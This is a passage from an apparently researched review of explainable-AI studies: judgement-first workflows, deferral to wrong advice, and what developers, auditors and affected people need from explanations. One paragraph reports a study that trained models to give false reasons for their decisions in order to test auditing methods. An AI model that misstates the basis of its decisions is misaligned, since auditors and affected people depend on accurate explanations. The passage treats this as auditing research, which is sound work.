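Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found two ways to remove the harm caused by showing people a model's weights. In their third experiment, people priced every flat before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes as well as the other participants did. In the fourth, a message pointed out when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Everyone then corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Such messages require software that recognises unusual cases, and a model can also be badly wrong about a case that looks ordinary.

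Asking for the person's own judgement first may also help professionals. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances in overnight recordings, sometimes with help from an opaque network and sometimes with help from the same network plus attributions and confidence scores. When they marked a recording themselves and then used the AI to review their work, their median score was about 30% higher with the more transparent version than with the opaque one. Working in this order took longer, and most of the specialists preferred having help from the start. The study had only eight participants and made several additions to the display, so it can't establish which addition helped.

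Kraft and colleagues also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people often deferred to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced them to think before accepting one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure that doesn't show people the advice at all. It collects the human and AI judgements independently and breaks the tie when they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three.

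### Developers, auditors and people affected by decisions

Most of these studies are about people making decisions with a model's help. Developers instead need to find and repair faults, and they have time to test a suspicion by changing the model. There is good evidence that reading a model can help with this. The pneumonia plots revealed risky patterns that the original team had missed, and heat maps showed that one network relied on agar. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used their model's weights to work out which flats would fool it. But these are individual successes, so we can't tell from them how many faults developers miss.

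Auditors need evidence that does not depend on trusting the developer or the model's account of itself. They have benefited from access to outputs and records, which was enough for Obermeyer and colleagues to find the bias in the cost algorithm. Access to the internals helps only if it reveals something that questioning the model does not. *Pando* (2026) proves a limit on how much it can add. If an auditor can already predict 95% of a model's answers from its past responses, no inspection method can improve that by more than five percentage points. To test such methods, the researchers trained some models to give false reasons, such as citing a user's tool access when the decision depended on logging. Inspection can help most in cases like these, where the model's own explanation is misleading.

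A person refused a loan or parole needs an accurate reason for that decision that they can challenge or act on. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, include "actionable" and "consistent" among five needs that explanations should meet, and argue for networks that are interpretable by design. Reasons are not consistent if they change when a lender retrains its model, as they did in the simulation by Caraker and colleagues. The evidence of benefit is thinnest for people subject to such decisions, because the trials measured how well participants judged other people's cases, not whether anyone overturned a wrong decision about themselves.

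Surveys show what affected people want, not what helps them. *Artificial intelligence in oncology* reports a survey in which 84% of patients said AI would be more acceptable if health professionals stayed involved. The paper argues that doctors can supervise an AI system only if they can see how it reached its recommendation. Seeing this may be necessary, but the experiments on overreliance suggest that it is not enough. A patient is better protected if the doctor forms an opinion before seeing the AI's.
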